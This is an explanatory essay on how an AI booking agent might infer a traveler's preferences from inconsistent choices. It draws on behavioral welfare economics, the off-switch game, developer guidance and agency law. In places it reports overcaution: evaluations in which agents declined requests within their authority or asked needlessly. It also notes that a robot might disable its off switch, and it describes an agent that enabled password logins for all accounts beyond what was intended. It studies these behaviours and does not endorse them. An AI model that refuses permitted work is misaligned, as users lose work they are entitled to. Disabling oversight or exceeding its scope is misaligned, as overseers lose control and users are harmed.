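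An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user opens an app for one video, which is worth 10 to her, and each further video she watches on impulse leaves her 1 worse off. If she watches two extra, she comes out 8 ahead. The platform then makes the app harder to put down, and she watches nine extra. Her usage has more than tripled, but she is now only 1 ahead. At eleven extra videos she is worse off than if she had never opened the app, and if she realizes this she will delete it. Until then, anyone judging by her usage would conclude that she liked the changes.

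In the model, some content changes that increase engagement make users happier and others make them less happy, so the platform can't tell from usage alone which effect a change had.

A booking agent could make the same mistake. If the traveler taps "yes" to a $15 seat upgrade whenever she is tired, an agent that treats each tap as a preference will offer her more upgrades, mostly late in the evening. It will keep raising its estimate of how much she values legroom until she reads her card statement and revokes its permission to spend.

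## Whether there is a settled preference to find

The traveler may have had no preference between flights A and B in January. She may never have considered whether a nonstop was worth $80 more, and may have formed an opinion only when she saw the booking. If so, an agent can't discover from her records which flight she really wanted in January, because she didn't yet have a preference.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) think this happens often enough to undermine much of behavioral welfare economics. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they criticize preference purification, which means reconstructing the preferences a person would have acted on without errors of reasoning.

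### The inner rational agent

Their main example comes from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who argue for nudging people towards better choices. A customer called Joe takes cake if the cafeteria puts cake at the front of the counter, and fruit if it puts fruit there. The cafeteria's director has to put something at the front. Sunstein and Thaler want her to choose the layout that makes customers better off by their own judgment, which they take to be what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

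Infante and colleagues' argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People's choices sometimes depend on things that have no bearing on their interests, such as where the cake is.
2. Purifiers treat such choices as errors and judge welfare by what the person would choose without errors.
3. The result is supposed to express the person's own judgment, and not an outside standard such as health.
4. It also has to be the same for every layout, or it can't tell the director which layout to use.
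5. Purifiers must therefore assume that each person has a capacity for reasoning that, once free of error, ranks the options the same way in every setting.
6. Nobody has explained how this reasoning works, and sound reasoning may leave some options unranked.
7. So we have no general reason to expect that such a ranking exists.

Infante and colleagues call the assumed capacity an inner rational agent, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They claim that purification makes sense only if people behave as though they were built this way, though they don't accuse anyone of believing it literally.

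To show that reasoning may leave options unranked, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise just like Joe. He knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but there may still be no formula for weighing one against the other. If there isn't, he can take whichever option is at the front, as Joe does, and it is hard to say what mistake he would be making. If we insisted that a rational person must rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, and we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

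In an experiment they describe, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had been given the mug and could sell it wanted $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which figure is wrong. The traveler may be similar. If the agent books A, she might refuse to pay $80 to switch to B, and if it books B, she might refuse to switch to A to save $80. In either case, the agent would conclude that she was content with the flight it had booked.

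Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If two companies sell the same electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has presumably misread it. Taking C when A is available is the same kind of mistake, so their argument doesn't count against ranking A above C. Choosing between A and B is more like choosing between cake and fruit, where neither choice is clearly a mistake.

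### Hausman's reply

The philosopher Daniel Hausman agrees that there are no inner rational agents but denies that purification needs them. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can infer that Joe has an underlying preference for fruit without imagining anything inside him that weighs all the considerations, so he rejects the fifth step.

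Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, respond by adding detail to Joe's story. Joe cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and some spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had brought too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Anyone who sides with Joe at the mirror has to say that he weighs these things correctly there and incorrectly at the counter, which again assumes the inner agent. Asking Joe which setting shows his true self has the same problem as asking the traveler which of her choices to follow.

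Hausman's reply seems to work when a person regrets a choice in every setting, and to fail when the regret comes and goes. The traveler regretted A on the night. If she would also have regretted paying the extra $80 for B once her card statement arrived, we can't conclude from her complaint that she really preferred B.

Hausman also suggests testing people's preferences in settings that present the options without bias. But an agent could ask a user which of two flights she prefers, or it could ask how much each flight is worth to her and compare the amounts. Neither method is obviously biased, yet for some kinds of options the two give systematically different rankings.

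### Making her attitudes consistent

Another defense of purification relies on structural rationality, which requires a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences to fit together, however she arrived at them. On this account, her purified preferences are those she would have if she were consistent but otherwise changed as little as possible. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this requires choosing fruit over cake, and intends to take cake anyway. Replacing his last intention with an intention to take fruit would make him consistent.

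This also denies the fifth step, and more successfully than Hausman does, because nothing inside Joe has to produce the ranking. But we could also make Joe consistent by dropping his intention to stay healthy. Defenders can break the tie with other evidence, such as that health is usually good for people. That may be sensible, but the deciding judgment then comes from general views about what is good for people, not from Joe.

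Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that purifiers are mistaken because, even if rationality requires a person to settle on one consistent ranking, it may not determine which one. Until she settles, there may be no fact about which option is better by her own standards. The traveler could become consistent by preferring A in both months or B in both, and either would change only one of her two choices.

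The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found modern decision theory, once had to resolve such a conflict among his own preferences. He preferred a sure $500,000 to a gamble that offered a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these preferences violated his own axioms, so he considered a third choice, between a sure $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He found he preferred the sure money, and reversed his second preference to match.

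Savage said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to his changing his mind, but they see no reason to think he had found the one correct answer. He felt more confident about the third choice and used it to settle the matter. When an agent asks the traveler to reconcile her rule with the booking, she too may be making up her mind rather than reporting what she already thought.

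### Bernheim's defense

Bernheim rejects the second step because he and Rangel define welfare by choices, not hidden preferences. If Joe chooses cake when the food is laid out one way and fruit when it is laid out another, and he understands his options both times, their unambiguous choice relation, P*, does not rank cake and fruit.

Infante and colleagues consider Bernheim and Rangel's approach similar to purification because it discards choices that people make when their thinking is impaired. But they acknowledge that it ranks two options only when the remaining choices between them agree. Thoma thinks this restriction is enough to avoid the fallacy.

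Bernheim's defense seems the most successful of the three, but it depends on accepting that A and B may have no ranking. It still needs a way to tell which choices to discard, and misunderstanding remains the safest reason to discard one. A post on an LSE blog similarly advises against assuming that inconsistent choices involve a mistake unless there are specific grounds, such as a false belief.

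### Four axioms that conflict

*Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2022) presents the problem as an impossibility result, and *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2023) states the axioms formally. Let c_d be the ranking a person's choices show in context d, and let ≻_d be the ranking that determines what is good for her in that context.

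- **Normative individualism:** x can be better for her than y only if she would choose x over y in at least one context. If she would choose x over y in every context, x is better.
- **Choice context-independence:** her choices are the same in every context, so c_d = c_d′ for any d and d′.
- **Normative context-independence:** what is good for her is the same in every context, so ≻_d = ≻_d′.
- **Consumer sovereignty:** what is good for her in each context is what she chooses there, so ≻_d = c_d.

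All four axioms are compatible with traditional economics, which assumes that if the traveler chooses B over A in one context, she does so in every context. Normative individualism then implies that B is better for her in every context, so the last two axioms hold.

Suppose she chooses flight A in January and flight B in March. Consumer sovereignty implies that A is better for her in January and B in March, but normative context-independence requires the same ranking in both months. We have to give up one of these principles. Normative individualism doesn't determine which, because she chooses each flight at least once.

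The term "impossibility result" somewhat overstates this finding. An analyst could still satisfy normative individualism and normative context-independence by ranking A above B in both months, or B above A in both, but would have no reason to choose one ranking over the other. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev conclude only that a general strategy for inferring true preferences from inconsistent choices "might be impossible".

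*Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2026) compares five approaches. Under all five, choices can depend on context, though Bernheim and Rangel keep the axiom of choice context-independence in their analysis by excluding conflicting choices. The table shows how each approach treats the other three axioms.

| Approach | How it judges what is good for her | What it gives up |
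|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | By choices that don't conflict | No axiom, but it leaves conflicting choices unranked |
| Thaler and Sunstein | By what she would choose without errors | Consumer sovereignty, and probably normative individualism |
| Harrison and Ross | By the preferences that best fit her choices in experiments | Consumer sovereignty |
| Sugden | By what she chooses at the time | Normative context-independence |
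| Kahneman | By her pleasure and pain from moment to moment | Consumer sovereignty, normative context-independence, and probably normative individualism |

### Where the analyst's values come in

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue more broadly that economists choose among these approaches partly based on their values, and should say so. Even deciding what counts as "context" involves a value judgment. They imagine a politician, Smith, whose team artificially boosts his visibility on social media. An economist might think voters ought to care about this because it shows that Smith is untrustworthy, but a particular voter might see it as ordinary campaigning. An agent makes a similar judgment if it decides that being stranded at an airport has no bearing on which flight is better for the traveler.

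One proposal is to keep normative individualism but replace consumer sovereignty with a weaker condition called consumer autonomy. Under this condition, an analyst should defer to a choice only if the person knows about the irrelevant things that influenced it. Suppose a traveler chose a flight that the app listed first because the airline had paid for the position. The agent should tell her this and let her choose again, instead of trying to calculate what she would have chosen from a neutral list. Knowing about an influence may not be enough, though, since people with poor self-control often know exactly what tempts them.

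Values can also enter without anyone noticing. Thoma points out that writers on nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier option, and that one statistical method for correcting risky choices in effect treats people as neutral about risk. *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, a 2026 working paper, makes a similar criticism in its title. Objectivism about welfare is the view that some things are good for a person whatever she wants. An agent that chooses the cheaper flight whenever it is in doubt is likewise applying its own view that saving money is good for people.

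### Three things "I wanted B" could mean

The traveler's complaint could support three different claims.

To say that she wanted B all along is to say that in January she already preferred B to A at these prices, on a night like the one in March. The best evidence would be choices she made in several settings before the dispute. If she regularly paid about $80 more for a nonstop, whether she was at home or stranded and whether the app listed flights by price or by speed, she probably had a settled preference. Her complaint alone is weak evidence of one.

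**She would have chosen B if asked.** This could be true even if she had no view in January, because people often form a preference when they have to choose. But there may be no single answer to what she would have chosen. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, even for the same delivery time. Similarly, suppose the traveler took the nonstop on nine of ten trips when the app listed the fastest flight first, but on only one of ten when it listed the cheapest first. What she "would have chosen" then depends on the list. (The agent should first check that she saw both flights.)

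Her complaint is direct evidence that she now wants B, and paying the $80 to switch would be stronger evidence. But wanting B now doesn't mean she would have chosen it before the booking, let alone that she wanted it in January.

Having no settled view is different from being indifferent. If the traveler were indifferent between the flights when B cost $80 more, she would take B if it cost $79 more. If she had no settled view, she might still be unable to decide at $79 or at $60, and her choice might depend on her mood. Thoma makes a similar point about someone who can't decide between two apartments and still can't when one of them gets slightly larger. To tell which is the case, an agent could look at how far the price difference has to move before her choices stop depending on the setting. If she would pay at most $50 extra for B in January and at most $100 in March, as we imagined earlier,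 there may be no true figure that both amounts measure inaccurately.

If she had no view in January, the agent didn't get her preference wrong by booking A, though it may still have been wrong not to ask. The agent can use any view she formed in March for the next booking without deciding whether it reflects her true self.

The agent may also need a single figure to work with. Infante and colleagues compare this to a doctor who must treat an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The doctor can reasonably adjust the answers to fit a consistent model, provided she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really thought. Similarly, an agent could record "$80 is about the most she'll pay for a nonstop" as a working assumption, but it shouldn't tell the user that this is what she wanted all along.

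### Protecting her opportunities

Sugden would stop trying to reconstruct the user's preferences. In 2004 he proposed an opportunity criterion, under which we judge an arrangement by what it allows people to choose, whatever the preferences behind their choices. He treats a person as responsible for all her actions, past and future, including those she would now rather not take. Infante and colleagues suggest treating citizens as principals and public officials as their agents. Citizens who know that their choices depend on context might still want officials to respect those choices.

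Some people seem to feel this way about themselves. *Do I contradict myself?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes someone whose favorite movie depends on their mood and who wouldn't want to lose those changes of mood. The traveler might likewise be happy being thrifty in January and treating herself in March.

An agent that followed Sugden would keep B available as long as it could. It would show her every flight, including those it expected her to dislike, and let her change her rule whenever she wanted. It wouldn't need to decide whether she was right in January or March.

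The criterion is less helpful when someone else is influencing her choices. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev compare a baker who displays her nicest desserts with a supermarket that uses scent to change customers' moods, and find nothing in Sugden's approach that clearly separates good marketing from manipulation. Thoma (2020) argues that Sugden's critique of purification doesn't justify such a radical alternative. Bernheim and Rangel's approach supports Thoma's argument, since it also doesn't rely on hidden preferences but still implies that A is better for the traveler than C.

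A further problem is that the agent has to choose some of the traveler's opportunities for her, because she hired it partly to avoid looking at lists of flights. Suppose a refundable ticket for A costs $135 and a nonrefundable one costs $120. If she switches to B, she will spend a total of $200 with the refundable ticket or $320 with the nonrefundable one. Neither ticket gives her better opportunities in every respect, so the agent has to estimate how likely she is to want B before deciding which to buy.

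## What the agent should do while the evidence is ambiguous

In March, the agent has to book a flight before it knows how the traveler will react. It can rule out C immediately, because P* ranks C below A.

Permission can complicate this step. If A had sold out, "the cheapest one" would authorize C and not B, so the agent would have to ask her before buying B, even though P* ranks B above C. With A available, the agent can book A, ask first, or do something that keeps B open.

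### Acting, asking or keeping B open

Suppose that a question would settle the matter, because the traveler would reply at once and know what she wanted. Let p be the probability that she doesn't want what the agent is about to do, L her loss if it goes ahead anyway, and k the cost of interrupting her. Acting costs her pL on average, while asking costs her k whatever she replies. So the agent should ask when

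pL > k

Say p is 0.2 and k is $2. The agent is considering buying the user a nonrefundable ride from the airport, which she will waste if a friend is picking her up. A shuttle costs $5, so buying it loses her 0.2 × $5 = $1 on average. That is less than k, so the agent should go ahead. A taxi costs $80, so the average loss is $16. That is more than k, so the agent should ask. A rule such as "act when you're 80% sure" doesn't work, because the agent is equally unsure in both cases.

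For the flights, suppose again that avoiding two stops is worth either $50 or $130 to her. If it is worth $130, she prefers B, and booking A leaves her $50 worse off. The table also includes the refundable ticket for A, which costs $15 more.

| What the agent does | Loss if she prefers A | Loss if she prefers B | Average if p = 0.2 | Average if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books nonrefundable A | $0 | $50 | $10 | $20 |
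| Asks first | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Books refundable A, and B still has seats later | $15 | $0 | $12 | $9 |
| Books refundable A, and B sells out | $15 | $65 | $25 | $35 |

Asking is easily the best choice if she can answer. If she can't, the refundable ticket is better once p is above about 23%, provided B still has seats when she looks, and with two left it may not. A free hold on B would be even better, if the airline offers one. The extra $15 also goes beyond "the cheapest", so the agent needs her permission to spend it, which she could have given in January.

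The rule compares costs but doesn't give the agent permission to act. If the agent were 95% sure that she preferred B, booking B would cost her only 0.05 × $30 = $1.50 on average, less than the cost of a question. The agent should still ask, because she hasn't authorized the extra $80.

### When a question doesn't settle the matter

If the traveler is on another plane, asking her means waiting, and A may sell out before she lands. The agent should then take the least harmful step she has authorized and tell her promptly. It shouldn't treat an unanswered message as a yes. It would do better to ask her in January what it should do when it can't reach her, since one answer would cover every later case.

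She may also approve things by habit. If she stops only a fraction c of the acts she doesn't want, and never stops one she does want, a question saves her cpL on average, and the agent should ask when that is more than k. If she catches half of the unwanted acts, asking about the taxi is still worthwhile, because it saves $8 and costs $2. If she approves everything, the question saves her nothing and leaves a record that makes it look as if she had considered the act. Frequent small questions probably strengthen the habit, so asking about the shuttle today may make her less careful about the taxi next month.

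Her answer may also depend on the wording. She might say yes to both "Save $80 by taking two stops?" and "Skip both stops for $80?" The agent can reduce this effect by giving the prices and stops for both flights together. If her answer still varies with the wording, she may have no settled preference. The agent still has a reason to ask, because her answer gives it permission to act.

### The off-switch game

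The ask-or-act rule is closely related to a well-known argument that a machine has reason to defer to a person when it is uncertain about her aims. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would leave its off switch working. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to a human, U, which could be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

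Suppose the human allows the action exactly when it isn't bad for her. Waiting then gives her U if U is positive and 0 otherwise, which we can write as max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than what she would get from either of the other options:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The robot therefore never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better if it thinks that U could be positive or negative. The gain from waiting is

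Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)}

This is the smaller of two average losses: the loss from never acting, even when the action would have been good, and the loss from always acting, even when it might be bad.

Suppose our agent proposes A, and the traveler takes B if she says no. With p = 0.2, A has an 80% chance of being $30 better for her than B and a 20% chance of being $50 worse. Booking A without asking is worth $14 to her on average, and waiting for her answer is worth 0.8 × $30 = $24. Asking therefore gains her $10, which equals pL. The ask-or-act rule is the off-switch calculation with a cost for interrupting, which the original game leaves out. In that game, a robot that was 99% sure of A would still wait, because waiting gains 50 cents on average, but it would act if interrupting her cost $2.

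The argument depends on the human usually being right. Suppose the traveler gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever flight is better for her. Waiting is then worth 24(1 − e) − 10e = 24 − 34e dollars, which is more than $14 only if e is below about 29%. If the agent were 99% sure of A, waiting would be better only if e were below about 1.7%. So the more confident the agent is, the less human error it takes to make deferring look worse than acting.

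Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is unsure and her decisions depend strongly on what is good for her. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The robot should wait only if the first term is larger. The first term is not larger in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, so the car should not show the toddler a big red off switch.

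When a tired traveler says no, she withdraws the agent's permission even if she is mistaken, because she is an adult. The game's reasoning could justify ignoring her if the agent's estimates were right, because the game's payoff depends only on how well she does. The agent can use that calculation to decide whether a question is worth asking, but not whether to obey the answer.

Making an agent as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem either. In the model, an agent that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. The model assumes that the agent can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and decide for itself.

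*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs about U and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics. The agent would still have to estimate how often the traveler is wrong, which it can't learn from her behavior alone.

### What developers tell their models

In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Claude should consider the goals behind a request and the standards a user might not think to mention, such as keeping to the programming language she already uses. A dislike of two-stop flights could be one such standard. But Claude should not assume more than is reasonable about what she "really" wants, and should ask when there is genuine ambiguity.

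Their guidance on scope is that if Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Here, that would mean booking A and mentioning B, or mentioning B before booking if the ticket is nonrefundable. They also write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", so a needless question has a downside.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes misreading a task from understanding it and executing it badly. To avoid misreadings, the model should work out which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This is close to the ask-or-act rule, at least if "sensitive" includes how much harm a wrong assumption would do. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world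 side effects.

Microsoft's September 2026 draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, relies more on fixed checkpoints. According to Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, autonomous work must have an agreed stopping condition, and the model needs renewed authorization to continue past it. The model must also show the user "durable operations" before running them. A nonrefundable booking presumably counts as one, so the traveler would see A before the agent paid for it. Most students in the study of delegation regret wanted this preview.

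The draft also ranks users' wishes below the policies of the company that deploys the model, and both below the code itself. If a travel company told its agent never to book above the lowest fare, that policy would take priority over the traveler's wish for B. The model must fail a task rather than seriously violate the code to finish it. Microsoft does not yet train its models on the draft. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond.

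Anthropic and Microsoft agree that text an agent comes across while working has no authority of its own. If the airline emails "Accept your new itinerary now", the agent learns about the airline's offer but not about what the traveler wants.

Checkpoints are easier to audit than judgment, because anyone can see whether the agent showed the user a durable operation before running it. But they apply regardless of the stakes, so a nonrefundable $5 shuttle would trigger the same check as an $80 taxi. Microsoft (2019) had earlier given designers of AI products a more flexible guideline to clarify the user's goals or scale back the service when unsure of them. A booking agent could scale back by sending the user a list of flights to choose from.

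### Do agents ask when they should?

Guidance that relies on judgment works only if models judge well, and experiments from 2026 suggest that many ask questions too often or too rarely. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with underspecified instructions. The agents could question a simulated user, who would clarify anything the full instructions covered, but they still did worse than when they were given the full instructions.

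A language model then looked for faults in the agents' questions. The most common was packing several questions into one. In trials where the agent asked anything, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed 38% of the time, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little 31% of the time. Across all models, agents asked for too little in 26% of these trials, and in 48% of those where the task failed. Poor questions may have caused some of the failures, or hard tasks may have caused both the poor questions and the failures. The percentages leave out trials in which the agent never asked, which could be the worst cases. Newer models may behave differently.

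Telling a model to ask doesn't seem to fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to clarify either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training with two rewards, one for questions whose answers make the correct response more likely and one that depends on whether the request was ambiguous. This could teach a model to recognize ambiguity, but the model would also need to consider the stakes, since the shuttle and the taxi are equally ambiguous.

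Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* found similar overcaution. Agents told their legal duties to the user almost always asked for confirmation when the test required it, but needless concerns about authorization also led them to decline requests within their authority. The samples were tiny, and one of the duties was relevant in only one of the seven scenarios.

Asking more questions doesn't always help, either. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 underspecified software tasks to see which kinds of missing information mattered most for success. Extra questions could waste the user's effort, and irrelevant or unusable answers offset whatever the agent learned by asking. Some questions are also harder to answer than others. The traveler could probably answer "Would you pay $80 more to avoid two stops tonight?" more easily than "How much do you value convenience?"

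An agent can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which classifies how research agents handle vague queries, distinguishes this from asking a question and from not noticing the problem. Stating the assumption works well for a written report, because the reader can correct it and ask for another draft. If the agent books a nonrefundable flight, the correction would come too late.

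The traveler's case may be harder than these tests because her instruction looks complete. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a query underspecified when the query and its context are not enough to determine the intended actions. "Rebook the cheapest one" picks out exactly one flight, so an agent could easily conclude that nothing is missing. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent asks for more detail after an attempted action fails. But booking A would succeed, so no error would prompt the agent to ask. It would have to notice that two stops and an $80 price gap are unlike the cancellations she probably had in mind.

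### Changing the rule after a complaint

Suppose the agent booked A and the traveler said she wanted B. The agent has three options for the next cancellation. It can keep booking the cheapest flight. It can add a narrow exception and book a nonstop if the cheapest flight has two stops and the nonstop costs at most $80 more. Or it can replace the rule and always book a nonstop. Here is what the agent would book under each option for her next three cancelled flights.

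| Flights available | Leave the rule | Add the exception | Replace the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: nonstop $90, one stop $120 | Nonstop | Nonstop | Nonstop |
| June: one stop $110, nonstop $150 | One stop | One stop | Nonstop |
| August: two stops $130, nonstop $200 | Two stops | Nonstop | Nonstop |

The agent can't tell from her complaint whether to add the exception or replace the rule, because either change would have booked B in March. The rule may not need to change at all, since she may have been unhappy about bad luck or about not being asked. Other exceptions fit the complaint equally well. If she was bothered by having two stops the night before an interview, she may be happy with the two-stop flight in August.

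The agent can act before it settles on a rule. In April, the nonstop is the right choice under all three rules, so the agent can book it without asking. For June and August, suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance she would want the old rule, a 40% chance she would want the exception, and a 20% chance she would want nonstops every time.

In June, only a traveler of the last kind would object to the one-stop flight. If she would pay $45 to avoid one stop, she loses $5 by taking the flight that is $40 cheaper. The average loss is 0.2 × $5 = $1, so the agent should book the one-stop flight without asking. In August, there is a 60% chance that she wants the nonstop. If avoiding two stops is worth $130 to her, booking the two-stop flight to save $70 leaves her $60 worse off, for an average loss of 0.6 × $60 = $36. If avoiding them is worth only $50, booking the nonstop leaves her $20 worse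 off, for an average loss of 0.4 × $20 = $8. Both averages are well above the $2 threshold for asking, so the agent should ask. Her answer will also help it decide whether to change the rule.

If the agent has to propose a change before then, the narrow exception is safer than replacing the rule. In our earlier example, only five cancellations in 100 were like the one in March, and in the rest a nonstop cost $20 more and gave her nothing she cared about. Compared with leaving the rule alone, the exception leaves her better off by an average of $2.50 per cancellation if avoiding two stops is worth $130 to her, and worse off by $1.50 if it is worth $50. Always booking a nonstop leaves her worse off by $16.50 in the first case and $20.50 in the second. If she later complains about a one-stop flight too, the exception was too narrow, and replacing the rule becomes more reasonable.

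The agent can suggest the exception when it asks her to reconcile the rule with the booking. But it needs her agreement before it spends money based on that exception, because a complaint about a cheap flight doesn't authorize the agent to book a more expensive one.

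## How an auditor reconstructs what was authorized

An auditor reviewing the March booking has to work out what permission the agent had when it paid for flight A. Courts have long answered this question about human agents, and the Restatement (Third) of Agency (American Law Institute, 2006) summarizes the US answers. The Restatement doesn't bind courts, but they often follow it.

### Authority and ratification

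Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it "reasonably believes", based on what the principal has conveyed to it, that she wants it to act that way. Under section 2.02, whether that belief is reasonable depends on what she meant by her words, if the agent knows. If it doesn't, the belief's reasonableness depends on how a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood her words in context. Authority also covers steps necessary or incidental to what she asked for.

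So "rebook the cheapest one" gave the agent authority to buy A only if it had no reason to know that she meant something narrower. If she had told it last year that she never takes connecting flights, a reasonable assistant would have read "the cheapest one" as "the cheapest nonstop", and A would be unauthorized even though it fits her words. Her later complaint can't make the purchase unauthorized, because under section 3.10 a principal can withdraw authority at any time, but the withdrawal takes effect only once the agent has notice of it.

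Approval, however, can apply retroactively. Under section 4.01, a person ratifies an unauthorized act by showing that she accepts it as binding, or by acting in a way that justifies that assumption. The law then treats the act as if she had authorized it. If the agent had bought B without permission and the traveler had flown on it knowing that it cost $80 more, she would probably have ratified the purchase. If the confirmation message had given only the departure time and she had assumed the fare was the same, she wouldn't be bound under section 4.06, because she didn't know a material fact and didn't realize she was missing one. But she couldn't keep the seat and reject the fare, because section 4.07 doesn't allow partial ratification.

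Under an exception in Section 4.02, if she keeps B only because the ticket is nonrefundable and she would otherwise lose $200, the airline can hold her to the purchase, but the agent can't use her acceptance as a defense against her. An auditor therefore shouldn't conclude that she forgave the agent just because she kept the ticket.

### Software is not a legal agent

None of this applies directly to an AI agent. A comment on section 1.04 describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so a program can't be an agent in the legal sense. A booking made by software is legally the act of a person or company using a tool. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

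An auditor can still borrow the standard by asking what a reasonable human assistant would have concluded from the information the software had. This works fairly well for interpreting instructions, because section 2.02 already relies on an imaginary reasonable person whenever the agent doesn't know what the principal meant.

Comparing the agent to a human assistant works less well for deciding what the agent knew. A human assistant knows what she has read and remembers, but an AI agent may have access to ten years of email and have opened none of it. It seems fair to treat the agent as knowing whatever it opened, plus whatever a careful assistant would have looked up before a purchase of that size. For a $120 flight, that might include recent bookings but not old letters to a friend about airports.

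The analogy also doesn't settle who should pay. A human agent who exceeds her authority may owe her principal damages, but a program owns nothing, so the user, the seller or the company that runs the program has to bear the loss.

### The order of the evidence

The timing in section 2.01 suggests an order for the auditor's work.

1. Fix the record as it stood when the agent paid. This includes the instruction, the screens on which the traveler gave permission, the flights and fares on offer, and whatever the agent looked up.
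2. Rule out execution error. If the agent was trying to buy A and bought C by mistake, there is no instruction to interpret.
3. List the readings of the instruction that a reasonable assistant could have held. "The cheapest one" could mean the lowest fare of all, the lowest fare among flights she would normally take, or "don't spend more than you need to."
4. Test each reading against her past choices, using only those the agent could have known about.
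5. Only then consider the later reaction, and note what she had learned by that time, such as B's fare or a missed connection.

Suppose the record shows ten earlier trips on which a nonstop cost about $80 more, and she took the nonstop on nine of them. The first reading then looks doubtful, and a reasonable assistant would at least have asked her. If she instead took the cheaper flight on nine of them, her words and habits agree, and A was authorized. If the agent had no earlier trips to go on, it had little besides her words, which support A.

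Past choices can mislead the auditor too. The user may have written the rule because she was tired of paying for nonstops, in which case the nine nonstops are examples of what she wanted to stop buying. Trips she booked for herself after writing the rule would be better evidence than earlier ones.

The complaint comes last to limit the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found. One auditor could complete the first four steps and write down a finding on authorization before a colleague opens the complaint. She will still guess that somebody complained, since few companies audit bookings that nobody complained about. Mixing in some of those would make her less sure, and would also show how often she finds fault with them.

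The auditor should then report three findings separately, because they rest on different evidence and the traveler may be right about one and wrong about another.

| Question | Main evidence | Finding for March |
|---|---|---|
| Was A authorized? | Steps 1 to 4 | Yes, unless the agent had reason to know she avoids connections |
| What does she prefer now? | Her reaction, and whether she would pay | B over A if the price were the same; unknown at $80 more |
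| What should change? | All of it | The agent should ask before it books two stops to save a large sum |

If her complaint is "I told you about connections in November," the auditor should go back to the first step and look for the message.

### Missing information and misread intentions

Errors of execution and errors of interpretation can look the same from outside, because either can leave the user with the wrong result. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates them by whether the agent understood the task. An agent that clicks "Delete" when it meant to save a file has made an error of execution. Another agent, asked to set up a restricted account on a computer, deliberately turned on password logins for every account because it thought the task required this. That was an error of interpretation, because the agent correctly carried out a plan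 the user didn't want.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, draw finer distinctions. They collected 170 failed runs by AI agents, in settings that ranged from retail customer service to cloud-computing incidents. In each run, annotators identified the first failure from which the agent never recovered and gave it one of nine causes. Three of these bear on disputes about instructions:

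- In cases of *under-specified user intent*, the agent didn't have the information it needed at that point.
- In cases of *intent–plan misalignment*, it misinterpreted the user's goal or constraints and so made the wrong plan.
- In cases of *instruction or plan adherence failure*, it departed from its directions or from the agreed plan.

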